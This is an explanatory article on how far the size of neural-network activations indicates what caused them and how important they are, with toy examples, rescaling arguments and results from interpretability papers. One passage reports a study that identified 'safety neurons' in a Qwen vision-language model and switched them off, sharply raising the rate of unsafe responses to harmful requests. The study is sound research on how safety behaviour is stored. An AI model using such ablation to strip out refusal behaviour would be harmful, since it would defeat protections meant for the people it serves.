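# What the size of a neural network's activations reveals about their causes and their importance

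## Activations, channels and three questions about their size

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It consists of layers of simple components called units. For each input, every unit produces one number, its activation, and some activations are far larger than others.

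Two lines of research use those differences. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the work as breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does and testing the proposal. Pruning deletes parts of a network to save memory and make it run faster. Researchers in both fields have to choose which of a great many units to focus on, and the size of a unit's activation is an obvious guide, though it is less clear what a large activation is evidence of.

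### Units, filters and channels

A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while activations change with the input. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −4 and a bias of 1, the total is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so the activation is also 3. If the second input rises to 2, the total drops to −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

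*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "neuron" for a value that has passed through a nonlinear function of this kind, and calls the other individual values in a network units or dimensions. The looser usage, which calls all of them units, is precise enough for questions about size.

Networks that process images mostly use convolutional layers. Such a layer moves small blocks of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) represent a layer's activations as a C × H × W array, with C channels of H rows and W columns each. Near the output of the image classifiers they compared, each channel was a 7 × 7 grid, so each filter produced 49 activations per photograph.

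A norm reduces those 49 numbers to one, so that whole channels can be compared. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, and it gives more weight to a few large values. A channel with the four activations 3, 0, 4 and 0 has an L1 norm of 7 and an L2 norm of 5. "Activation magnitude" means either the absolute value of a single activation or the norm of a group.

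The norm of a filter is computed from its weights alone, while the norm of its channel is computed from activations and so depends on which pictures go in. A filter with large weights can have a channel full of zeros if every total it produces on those pictures is negative.

### The residual stream and normalisation

Language models are mostly transformers, a design that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token, and every layer adds its own output to it. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added:

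$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward part contains neurons much like the units above. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The model then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The rotation would change the size of individual coordinates but not the L2 norm of the whole vector. Neurons can't be rotated freely in this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

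Normalisation layers in modern transformers rescale the vector before each attention or feed-forward block. The standard version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and other models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With either method, the vectors (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) come out practically identical, so the block receives almost no information about the vector's original overall size. Size relative to the other entries survives, but one enormous entry makes the divisor large and so shrinks all the others.

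### Gradients and ablation

Two further tools measure how an activation affects the output. One is the gradient, the rate at which an output changes when an activation changes by a tiny amount and the network recomputes whatever depends on it. If a score contains the term 3h and h appears nowhere else, the gradient of the score with respect to h is 3. A backward pass, which runs from the output towards the input, computes the gradients for all units at once.

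Ablation is cruder. The experimenter overwrites an activation with some other value, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the result with the original output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the effect as

$$\Delta F(o) = F(\mathrm{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o),$$

where F is the output of interest, o the original activation and õ its replacement. Zero ablation sets õ to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over many inputs. In the example above, if h is 2, zero ablation lowers the score by 6. If the average of h also happens to be 2, mean ablation does nothing at all. The replacement value is a baseline, a reference point against which one measures the effect, and it is part of the result. Ferrando and colleagues add a warning about zero in particular: it may be a value that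 the unit never takes in normal operation, in which case the experiment puts the network in a state that tells little about its ordinary working.

Ablation also captures both a unit's direct and indirect effects on the output. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the output of an attention head or feed-forward block by a gate that is either 1 or 0. Setting the gate to 0 removes the component's direct contribution to the final logits and changes the input to every later layer, so those layers' contributions change too.

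### Three questions

*What in the input caused this value?* Stimulus attribution answers this question by naming a property of the input, such as stripes or a past-tense verb. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the simplest method is to collect the inputs on which a unit is most active and look for what they have in common.

*How much does this value contribute to this output?* Output attribution answers this question with a signed number that holds for one input and one output. In *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), the question for transformers is how much each attention head or feed-forward block contributed to a single prediction. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can calculate what each component added directly to the logit of the predicted token if we treat the divisor in the last normalisation layer as a constant. Effects that run through later layers are harder to calculate.

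*What would the network lose without this unit?* This loss is the unit's importance, the fall in performance over a whole dataset when the unit is removed. Measuring it requires a task and a measure of success, usually accuracy, and the result depends on the data. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time and recorded the loss of accuracy on each class. Accuracy on particular classes depended mostly on a small number of units. A unit that is vital to only one class could easily seem dispensable when accuracy is averaged over a thousand classes.

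The cause of an activation and its effect can concern quite different subjects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature (their word for a neuron or a direction in the space of activations) that responds mainly to sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model's output shifted towards war. The feature promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which explains the connection, but nobody could have predicted the shift just from the sentences that activate the feature.

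A unit's output attribution can differ from its importance because attribution concerns a single prediction, while importance concerns a whole dataset. A unit can raise a label's score without changing which label scores highest, and it can improve the prediction on one input but worsen it on another.

Published work does not use separate terms for these. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use "importance" for a unit's influence on the prediction for one input and also for its influence over a set of inputs. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses the word for a neuron's contribution to performance. Zhang and colleagues, describing methods that rank components by magnitude, call the norm itself an "importance score", which makes a component with a larger norm more important by definition.

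### A network with three units

A toy network illustrates these questions. Its inputs are four equally common kinds of picture: those with stripes and a wheel, only a wheel, only stripes, and neither. Its three units behave as follows.

- Unit A is always 10. A ReLU unit with a bias of 10 and incoming weights of zero would do this.
- Unit B is 8 when the picture contains stripes and 0 otherwise.
- Unit C is 0.5 when the picture contains a wheel and 0 otherwise.

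The network combines them into one output, a score for the label "car":

$$\text{car score} = A + 0.05B + 20C - 10$$

For the picture with stripes and a wheel, this gives 10 + 0.4 + 10 − 10 = 10.4. There are few enough values to print them all.

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and a wheel | 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 10.4 |
| Wheel only | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
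| Stripes only | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 5.2 |

A has the highest mean activation, followed by B and then C, whose mean is a fortieth of A's. The order is the same for the largest values (10, 8 and 0.5), the L1 norms over the four pictures (40, 16 and 1) and the L2 norms (20, about 11.3 and about 0.7). Someone who had to delete one unit based only on the activations would delete C.

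Which of the three units matters most?

### The appeal of size

Answering from the activation columns alone is attractive mostly because it takes little work. Running the network once on an input, called a forward pass, produces every activation in it. Ranking units by size then requires neither gradients nor labels giving the right answer for each picture. Zhang and colleagues call the approach "training-free but data-dependent" and consider it fast enough to analyse large models in real time. Filter norms take even less computation because they require no forward pass.

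Ablation requires a separate forward pass for each unit. The image classifier that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied had 5,484 filters, so testing each one would take 5,484 extra passes for one photograph and more than half a million for a hundred. This is impractical for language models, where interpretability pipelines may deal with millions of features. Gradients avoid most of this computation, but the researcher must first choose which output to differentiate. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) cites that requirement as a reason to prefer a score computed from the forward pass, and uses one that combines activation magnitude with the size of a neuron's outgoing weights. Such a score does not depend on a particular training loss or target response, and it avoids backward signals, which can be noisy.

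Researchers often treat the size of an activation as a sign of its importance. Zagoruyko and Komodakis based their maps of where an image network concentrates on what they call the implicit assumption that the absolute value of a neuron's activation indicates the neuron's importance for that input. Pruning methods that rank filters or channels by norm make a similar assumption. For language models, Zhang and colleagues describe work by Lai and others, who averaged each neuron's activation over texts in two contrasting styles, such as positive and negative, and selected the neurons that were much more active on one style as candidates for switching off.

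The survey treats size only as a lightweight heuristic for a first pass, to narrow down the candidates before slower tests. A later layer may cancel a large activation, and if the chosen inputs never trigger the behaviour under study, the units responsible for it stay inactive and the ranking misses them.

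## Why an activation's size means little without its outgoing weights

Unit C has the smallest activations in the toy network but by far the largest outgoing weight, 20, which multiplies its activation in the car score. Someone could edit the weights to make C's activations a hundred times larger without changing any score, and could do the same for any other ReLU unit.

### The rescaling symmetry

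Multiplying a unit's total by a positive number c does not change its sign, so ReLU's output grows by the same factor:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \quad \text{for } c > 0$$

Take a unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v. If we multiply w and b by c, its activation grows by a factor of c on every input. If we also divide v by c, the next layer receives exactly what it received before:

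$$\frac{v}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w\cdot x + c\,b) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b)$$

With c = 100, C's activation on a picture with a wheel rises from 0.5 to 50, and its outgoing weight falls from 20 to 0.2. C still adds 10 to the car score, and all four scores in the table stay the same. But C's mean activation is now 25, compared with 10 for A and 4 for B. Deleting the unit with the smallest mean activation would remove C before the change and B after it. Ranking units by filter norm has the same problem, because the norm of C's incoming weights also grows a hundredfold.

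We can choose a different c for each unit. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the term "scale orbit" for the set of all weight settings that these changes can reach from a given network. Every setting in the orbit computes the same function. If each unit is active on at least one input, we can put the units in any order of activation size by choosing a suitable setting in the orbit.

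In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested how easily later layers can compensate for such a change. They trained a small image classifier, then permuted and randomly rescaled the channels of one layer. They froze the network up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). The network lost much less accuracy than when they applied a random rotation, which later weights cannot undo exactly.

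### Which activation functions allow it

The symmetry is exact for ReLU and for leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative totals instead of setting them to zero. It fails for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers. GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(2) is about 1.95, more than double. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), no c other than 1 satisfies the equation at every input for GELU or for SiLU, another smooth function.

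Many recent language models use SiLU inside a gated unit, SwiGLU, which has a symmetry of its own. Each neuron in a SwiGLU layer computes two totals from the same input and multiplies them, after passing only one of them through SiLU:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x)$$

The second total is linear, so multiplying $w_{\text{up}}$ by c and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by c leaves the layer's output unchanged. This also holds when c is negative, although every activation of the neuron then changes sign. The gate's weights cannot be rescaled in this way.

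A GELU neuron has less freedom, but its activation still reaches the next layer only after being multiplied by its outgoing weights. A GELU network, like any other, can have large activations with tiny outgoing weights.

### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation, common in image networks, standardises each channel separately. During training it subtracts the channel's mean over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* that the norm of the preceding filter can therefore be nearly anything without changing the layer's output. If we double all of the filter's weights, for example, the mean and standard deviation double too, which cancels the change. (A trained network uses stored averages in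 place of the batch's, so those have to double as well.)

We can then rescale γ instead. Multiplying γ and β by c and dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by c again changes only the size of the channel's activations. Ye and colleagues based a pruning method on γ.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm rescale a whole vector at once, so they do not cancel the scale of any one component. They make each component's effect depend on the length of the vector around it. For a residual stream x with d entries, and leaving out the learned scale,

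$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert_2}.$$

Suppose a neuron adds a vector of length 6 to the residual stream. If the stream then has length 10, the vector has length $0.6\sqrt{d}$ when it reaches the next block. If the stream has length 100, the same vector has length only $0.06\sqrt{d}$, although neither the activation nor the outgoing weights have changed. LayerNorm has the same effect after it subtracts the mean. Comparing activations across layers or tokens is therefore risky when their residual streams differ in length.

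There is also a symmetry of the whole stream. If we multiply the embedding and the output of every block by the same positive constant, each block still receives the same normalised input, and the logits stay the same too. Every number in the residual stream has grown. (This ignores a tiny constant that these layers add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.)

### The argument against raw magnitude

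The case against using size alone can be put as two premises and a conclusion.

1. If two networks differ only in the scales of their units, a valid measure of importance must rank the units in the same order in both.
2. Activation magnitude can rank them in different orders.
3. So activation magnitude is not, on its own, a valid measure of importance.

The second premise is the arithmetic for unit C. Someone might object to the first. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) uses a broader version, in which a pruning method should reach the same result on ReLU networks that compute the same function. That seems too strong. If we replaced C with two identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of 10, the network would compute the same function, but deleting one copy would change the output only half as much as deleting C did, so the units of the two networks differ in importance.

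The narrower premise follows from defining a unit's importance as the performance lost when it is removed. Zeroing C has the same effect whether its activation was 0.5 or 50. Mean ablation also gives the same result in both cases, because the mean grows by the same factor as the activation.

Asiaee measured how much the rankings can diverge. He took a small image classifier with 256 units in its last hidden layer, multiplied each unit's activations by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. No logit changed by more than 0.00001. He then compared the half of the units that a pruning method would keep before the rescaling with the half it would keep afterward, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either.

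Variance-based pruning removes the units whose activations vary least. The units it kept before and after rescaling had an overlap of 0.35, close to the overlap of about a third expected between two random halves. Even with rescaling factors between 0.1 and 10, the overlap was only 0.37. A score that multiplies the variance by the squared norm of the outgoing weights kept exactly the same units every time.

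*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) describes how the same symmetry also undermined certain measures of the breadth of the low-error region around a trained network. Rescaling changes these measures but not the network's function.

### Does training balance the weights?

Asiaee rescaled units by random factors, but training doesn't set their scales at random. If gradient descent keeps each unit's incoming and outgoing weights at similar sizes, the networks people prune in practice might never look like the rescaled ones.

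There is a good theorem behind this reply. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, studied gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that for every ReLU neuron the difference between the squared norms of the incoming and outgoing weights never changes during training:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\lVert w\rVert_2^2 - \lVert v\rVert_2^2\right) = 0$$

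The reason is short. Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and a the neuron's activation. For a single training example, leaving out the bias, the chain rule gives

$$w\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = v\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}.$$

Under gradient flow, the left side determines how fast $\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ changes and the right side how fast $\lVert v\rVert_2^2$ changes. The two rates are equal, so the difference between the squared norms stays constant. Networks usually start with small weights, so this difference starts small and, by the theorem, stays small.

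Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, pushes a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing norms toward equality. Suppose a unit has an incoming norm of 8 and an outgoing norm of 2, so its squared weights sum to 68. Rescaling both norms to 4 reduces the sum to 32 without changing the network's function. *PathProx* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this reasoning to prove that in any network with the smallest possible sum of squared weights for its function, every ReLU unit has equal incoming and outgoing norms.

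Asiaee's results on networks he had not rescaled also support the reply. He pruned the last layer of channels in ResNet-56, an image classifier, without retraining the network. Including outgoing weights in the score made almost no difference to accuracy. Keeping 75, 50 and 25 per cent of the channels gave accuracies of 67.2, 52.6 and 28.6 per cent with variance alone, and 67.0, 53.4 and 28.4 per cent with outgoing weights included.

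But the theorem implies that large imbalances persist just as small ones do. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) built a network of eight ReLU neurons that started with identical contributions to the output. One neuron had a large outgoing weight relative to its incoming weights, and the other seven had small ones. During training the first neuron learned the whole task, while the outgoing weights of the other seven shrank towards zero. Their incoming weights did not, so these neurons could still have sizeable activations while contributing almost nothing to the output. The network was a two-layer toy model with a deliberately imbalanced start, and Wang also shows that weight decay shrinks such an imbalance exponentially.

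The choice of training algorithm matters more for language models, because transformers are usually trained with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) extended the balancing results to residual networks and attention layers, though without normalisation layers. They showed that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which takes finite steps on small batches of data, approximately preserves the balance when the steps are small and the gradients stay bounded. For a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, they searched numerically for conserved quantities in a two-layer linear network and an attention layer, and found none beyond a trivial case with one weight in each layer. Adam therefore lacks this guarantee, though that doesn't mean it produces badly unbalanced networks.

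Even if each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights had equal norms, ranking neurons by activation size could misorder their outputs. Suppose one neuron has incoming and outgoing norms of 1 and an activation of 6, while another has norms of 2 and an activation of 4. The first adds a vector of length 6 to the next layer's input, and the second adds one of length 8. The second neuron's input matches its incoming weights less closely, so its activation is smaller, but its larger outgoing weights give it the larger output.

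So balancing makes a factor of 100 unlikely to arise by accident in many ReLU networks, and it helps explain why ranking by size often works tolerably. But checking whether a particular network is balanced means looking at its outgoing weights, and it is then easy to include them in the score.

### Scores that survive rescaling

The simplest score that rescaling doesn't change is the activation multiplied by the norm of its outgoing weights, because rescaling multiplies the activation by c and divides the norm by c. The activation multiplied by the gradient of an output with respect to it doesn't change either. Rescaling divides the gradient by c, since a change of a given size in the rescaled activation moves the output 1/c as much.

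The toy network has a single output, so the norm of each unit's outgoing weights is just the size of one number.

| Unit | Mean activation | Outgoing weight | Mean × weight | Variance × weight² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| C, rescaled | 25 | 0.2 | 5 | 25 |

Both products give C the same value before and after rescaling, but they rank A differently. The product with the mean ranks A first because the mean measures activations from zero. The product with the variance gives A a value of zero because the variance measures activations from their average, and A's activation is constant. Passing the rescaling test is only a minimum requirement, since giving every unit a score of 1 would also pass.

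*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* applies the first kind of score to gated neurons in models that process images and text. For neuron i and a dataset D, the score is

$$I_i(D) = \lVert \bar{a}_i\, w_i \rVert_2 = |\bar{a}_i|\,\lVert w_i\rVert_2,$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the neuron's mean activation over D and $w_i$ its vector of outgoing weights. The researchers selected the top 3 per cent of neurons in each layer on harmful requests and removed those that also scored highly on harmless ones. When they switched off the remaining neurons in a Qwen model, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response rose from 19.6 to 58.4 per cent where the text was the main source of harm, and from 30.7 to 51.2 per cent where the image was. Switching off random neurons did much less damage. The selected neurons clearly matter for refusals,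 but a comparison with random neurons can't tell us how much the outgoing weights added to the selection.

Rescaling the linear half of a gated neuron by c doesn't change the score, even when c is negative. But the score averages signed activations, so a neuron whose activation is 4 on half of the inputs and −4 on the other half scores zero, however large its outgoing weights are.

The score also ignores the direction of those weights. Suppose two neurons both have a mean activation of 5, with outgoing weights (3, 4) and (4, −3). Both score 25. If the output depends only on 4 times the next layer's first entry minus 3 times its second, the first neuron contributes 5 × (12 − 12) = 0 and the second 5 × (16 + 9) = 125. Two neurons with the same mean activation and outgoing weights (3, 4) and (−3, −4) would also score 25 each, even though they would cancel each other whenever their activations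 were equal.

The score also leaves out the effects of later layers, which may amplify a neuron's output, cancel it, or divide it by the large norm of the residual stream. The gradient depends on the direction of the outgoing weights and on every later layer, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes around the current activation, and removing a unit is rarely a tiny change.

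## What the strongest activations say about the inputs that cause them

A unit's outgoing weights determine what its activation does to the output, but they have nothing to do with what caused the activation. To find the cause, researchers usually label a unit by what its strongest inputs have in common. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves its inputs in the same order, so the label stays the same. (Gated neurons are less safe, because multiplying the linear half by −1 turns a neuron's highest activations into its lowest and so changes its top examples.)

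A label found this way describes the top of the unit's range, and it may or may not fit the rest.

### From strong inputs to a label

One approach is to construct the input. In activation maximisation, the researcher keeps the network's weights fixed, starts from a random image x and repeatedly changes its pixels in the direction that raises the unit's activation f(x) fastest. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes each step as

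$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x},$$

where η sets the size of the step. The resulting picture is known as a feature visualisation. It may be only a local maximum, so a different starting image can lead to a different picture.

Without further constraints, the pictures often look nothing like photographs, because extreme pixel values and fine repeating patterns can activate a unit strongly. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies random transformations to the image after each step. Its pictures for boat, car and horse directions exaggerated those objects, and some also showed more of the surrounding water, roads and grass. A picture can also mix several causes. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025),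 an enlarged picture for the "lemon" output of an image classifier contained whole lemons, close-ups and cut slices.

The other approach is to run the network on a dataset and keep the real inputs with the highest activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reviews several methods that do this. MILAN, which trains a network to write descriptions, uses the top 15 images for each unit, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. Bills and others showed GPT-4 the five text excerpts that most activated a neuron in a language model and asked what they had in common.

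Network Dissection works with parts of images. It treats the top 0.5 per cent of a channel's activations, taken over all positions in all images, as "on" and the rest as "off". It then looks for the concept whose hand-labelled regions overlap most with the "on" positions. For a channel with a 7 × 7 grid, 50,000 images would give 2.45 million activations, of which 12,250 would be "on".

### One value with many causes

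Consider a unit that responds to two properties of a picture, each measured from 0 to 2:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(3\,\text{stripes} + 2\,\text{orange} - 1)$$

Its activation is 2 when stripes are at 1 and there is no orange. It is also 2 when orange is at 1.5 and there are no stripes, or for any mixture in which the two weighted terms add up to 3. You therefore can't tell from the activation alone which picture went in.

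The highest value, 9, is more informative because the unit reaches it only when both properties are at 2, as in a picture of a tiger. But a second unit, ReLU(5 stripes + 4 orange − 9), also reaches 9 on that picture.

| Picture | Stripes | Orange | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Zebra | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Orange (the fruit) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Neither property | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

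Both units respond most strongly to tigers, but the label "tiger" fairly describes only the second. The first also responds strongly to zebras and noticeably to fruit, which someone who looked only at the strongest inputs would miss.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove a general version of this. Suppose we know a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them, and want to predict its activation on some other input. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any unit there is another with the same extremes on which the rule's error is at least that large. Knowing that the unit's activation only rises as its inputs rise doesn't help. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and units in trained networks may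 be easier to predict.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an ordinary network, the image classifier Inception-V1. They made a feature visualisation for each unit in the last layer, where each unit stands for one class, and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by real photographs. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored near 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, then, the activations caused by a synthetic cat image were no more similar to those caused by photographs of cats than to those caused by photographs of pizza, although the image activated the "cat" unit very strongly. They also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations almost at will with little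 or no loss of accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always looking at real examples as well. Their test covered one network and one way of making the pictures. Real examples also have weaknesses, and Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Nanfack and others showing that these examples can be manipulated too. Researchers still use activation maximisation, as in the 2025 examples of boats and lemons, and *Probing the Probes* treats its pictures only as a suggestion that a direction matches its concept.

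### How much of a channel's effect comes from its top images

Even a perfect description of the top examples covers only part of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng measured how large a part. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier, and set each of its channels to zero in turn while it classified the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For channel k and an image x with correct label y, they define the impact as

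$$I_k(x,y) = \frac{\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_k(x,y) - \Delta L_k(x,y)}{2}.$$

The first term is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly only with the channel, −1 if only without it, and 0 otherwise. This value is divided by the number of images the full network gets right. The second term is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it, divided by the total loss over the dataset. A positive impact means the channel helps on that image.

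They then sorted the images by the channel's mean activation, highest first, and calculated how much of the total impact came from the top fraction β. They call this share Top Impact:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|} \lvert I_k(x_{(i)}, y_{(i)})\rvert}{\sum_{(x_j,y_j)\in D} \lvert I_k(x_j,y_j)\rvert}$$

Here D is the dataset and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with the i-th highest activation. If every image mattered equally, the top 2 per cent of images would account for 2 per cent of the impact. The averages over channels were as follows.

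| Images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top half | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

The 15 images that MILAN would describe account for about 0.25% of a channel's effect. Explaining most of the effect would require looking at well over 10% of the dataset.

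The same table also supports using top examples. The top 15 images are only 0.03 per cent of the dataset, but each has almost nine times the impact of an average image. The factor is nearly eleven in the last group of layers and less than two in the first layer. An image from the top half has on average more than three times the impact of one from the bottom half. A researcher with time for only 15 images learns more about a channel's effect from the top 15 than from a random 15, especially in later layers.

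The shares are small partly because there are 49,985 images outside the top 15. Even if each of the top 15 had a hundred times the impact of every other image, together they would account for less than 3 per cent of the total. The formula also adds up absolute values, so a channel that slightly helps on 20,000 images and slightly hurts on another 20,000 gets a large total, although these effects nearly cancel on average. And the accuracy term counts a changed prediction in full even when two labels were almost tied and a tiny change was enough to switch them.

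The choice of zero ablation matters too, because it also changes a channel's value on the many images where the channel is at its usual level, but has no effect on images where the channel is already zero. A channel that detected one rare object and was zero otherwise would get all of its impact from its top images, and the average channel in ResNet-50 clearly doesn't behave this way.

Oikarinen and Weng divided a channel's activation range into eight equal intervals and counted the image classes in each, to see what the images that activate it less strongly contain. Neuron 140, a channel in the last group of layers, responded to birds over most of its range, with different kinds of bird at different levels. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at high values and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Methods that describe only the top images labeled it as a snow neuron and missed the dog-like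 animals, even though the lower intervals contain far more images. These two neurons are illustrations, so they don't show how common such a split is.

### The same neuron in different datasets

Top examples also depend on the dataset. The first toy unit would look like a stripe detector in a collection of zebras and horses, and like a detector of orange things in a collection of fruit.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that the final layer computes for a special token at the start and treated each number as a neuron.

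The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. The top sentences from the novels were about people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have found a clear label for the neuron.

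Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 lists of top examples, but in only 4 of the 29 random lists, so the top examples did have something in common. However, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Neurons also showed recognizable patterns no more often than random directions did. When Bolukbasi and colleagues chose random directions in the 768-dimensional space and listed the sentences furthest along them, both annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 lists. These "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, which can be rotated freely, so the result may differ for neurons in the feed-forward layers.

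Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each collection. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the furthest few tend to be neighbours and share a topic, whatever the direction represents. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator averaged 0.56 patterns per direction and another averaged 1.6.

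Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common tokens steadily rose or fell across five bands of a neuron's activation. Within a single dataset, it did so for between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance, but only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed such a trend in all four datasets. A label that holds in one dataset therefore needs testing in others.

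### Strong and weak activations of sparse autoencoder features

One reason a neuron resists a single label is that a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions $d_i$, called features, and rebuilds a vector of activations x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

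$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training favours accurate reconstructions with few features active at once. The weight $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. Researchers label features much as they label neurons.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They measured a feature's activation as $f_i(x)$ times the length of $d_i$, which stays the same if $d_i$ is made longer and $f_i(x)$ proportionally smaller.

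The strongest activations of one feature were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. For this feature and three others, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well the text matched the feature's label, using about 1,000 activations of each feature. It rated the text with the strongest activations as a close match, and its ratings fell as activations weakened. The researchers had chosen the four features for their simple meanings.

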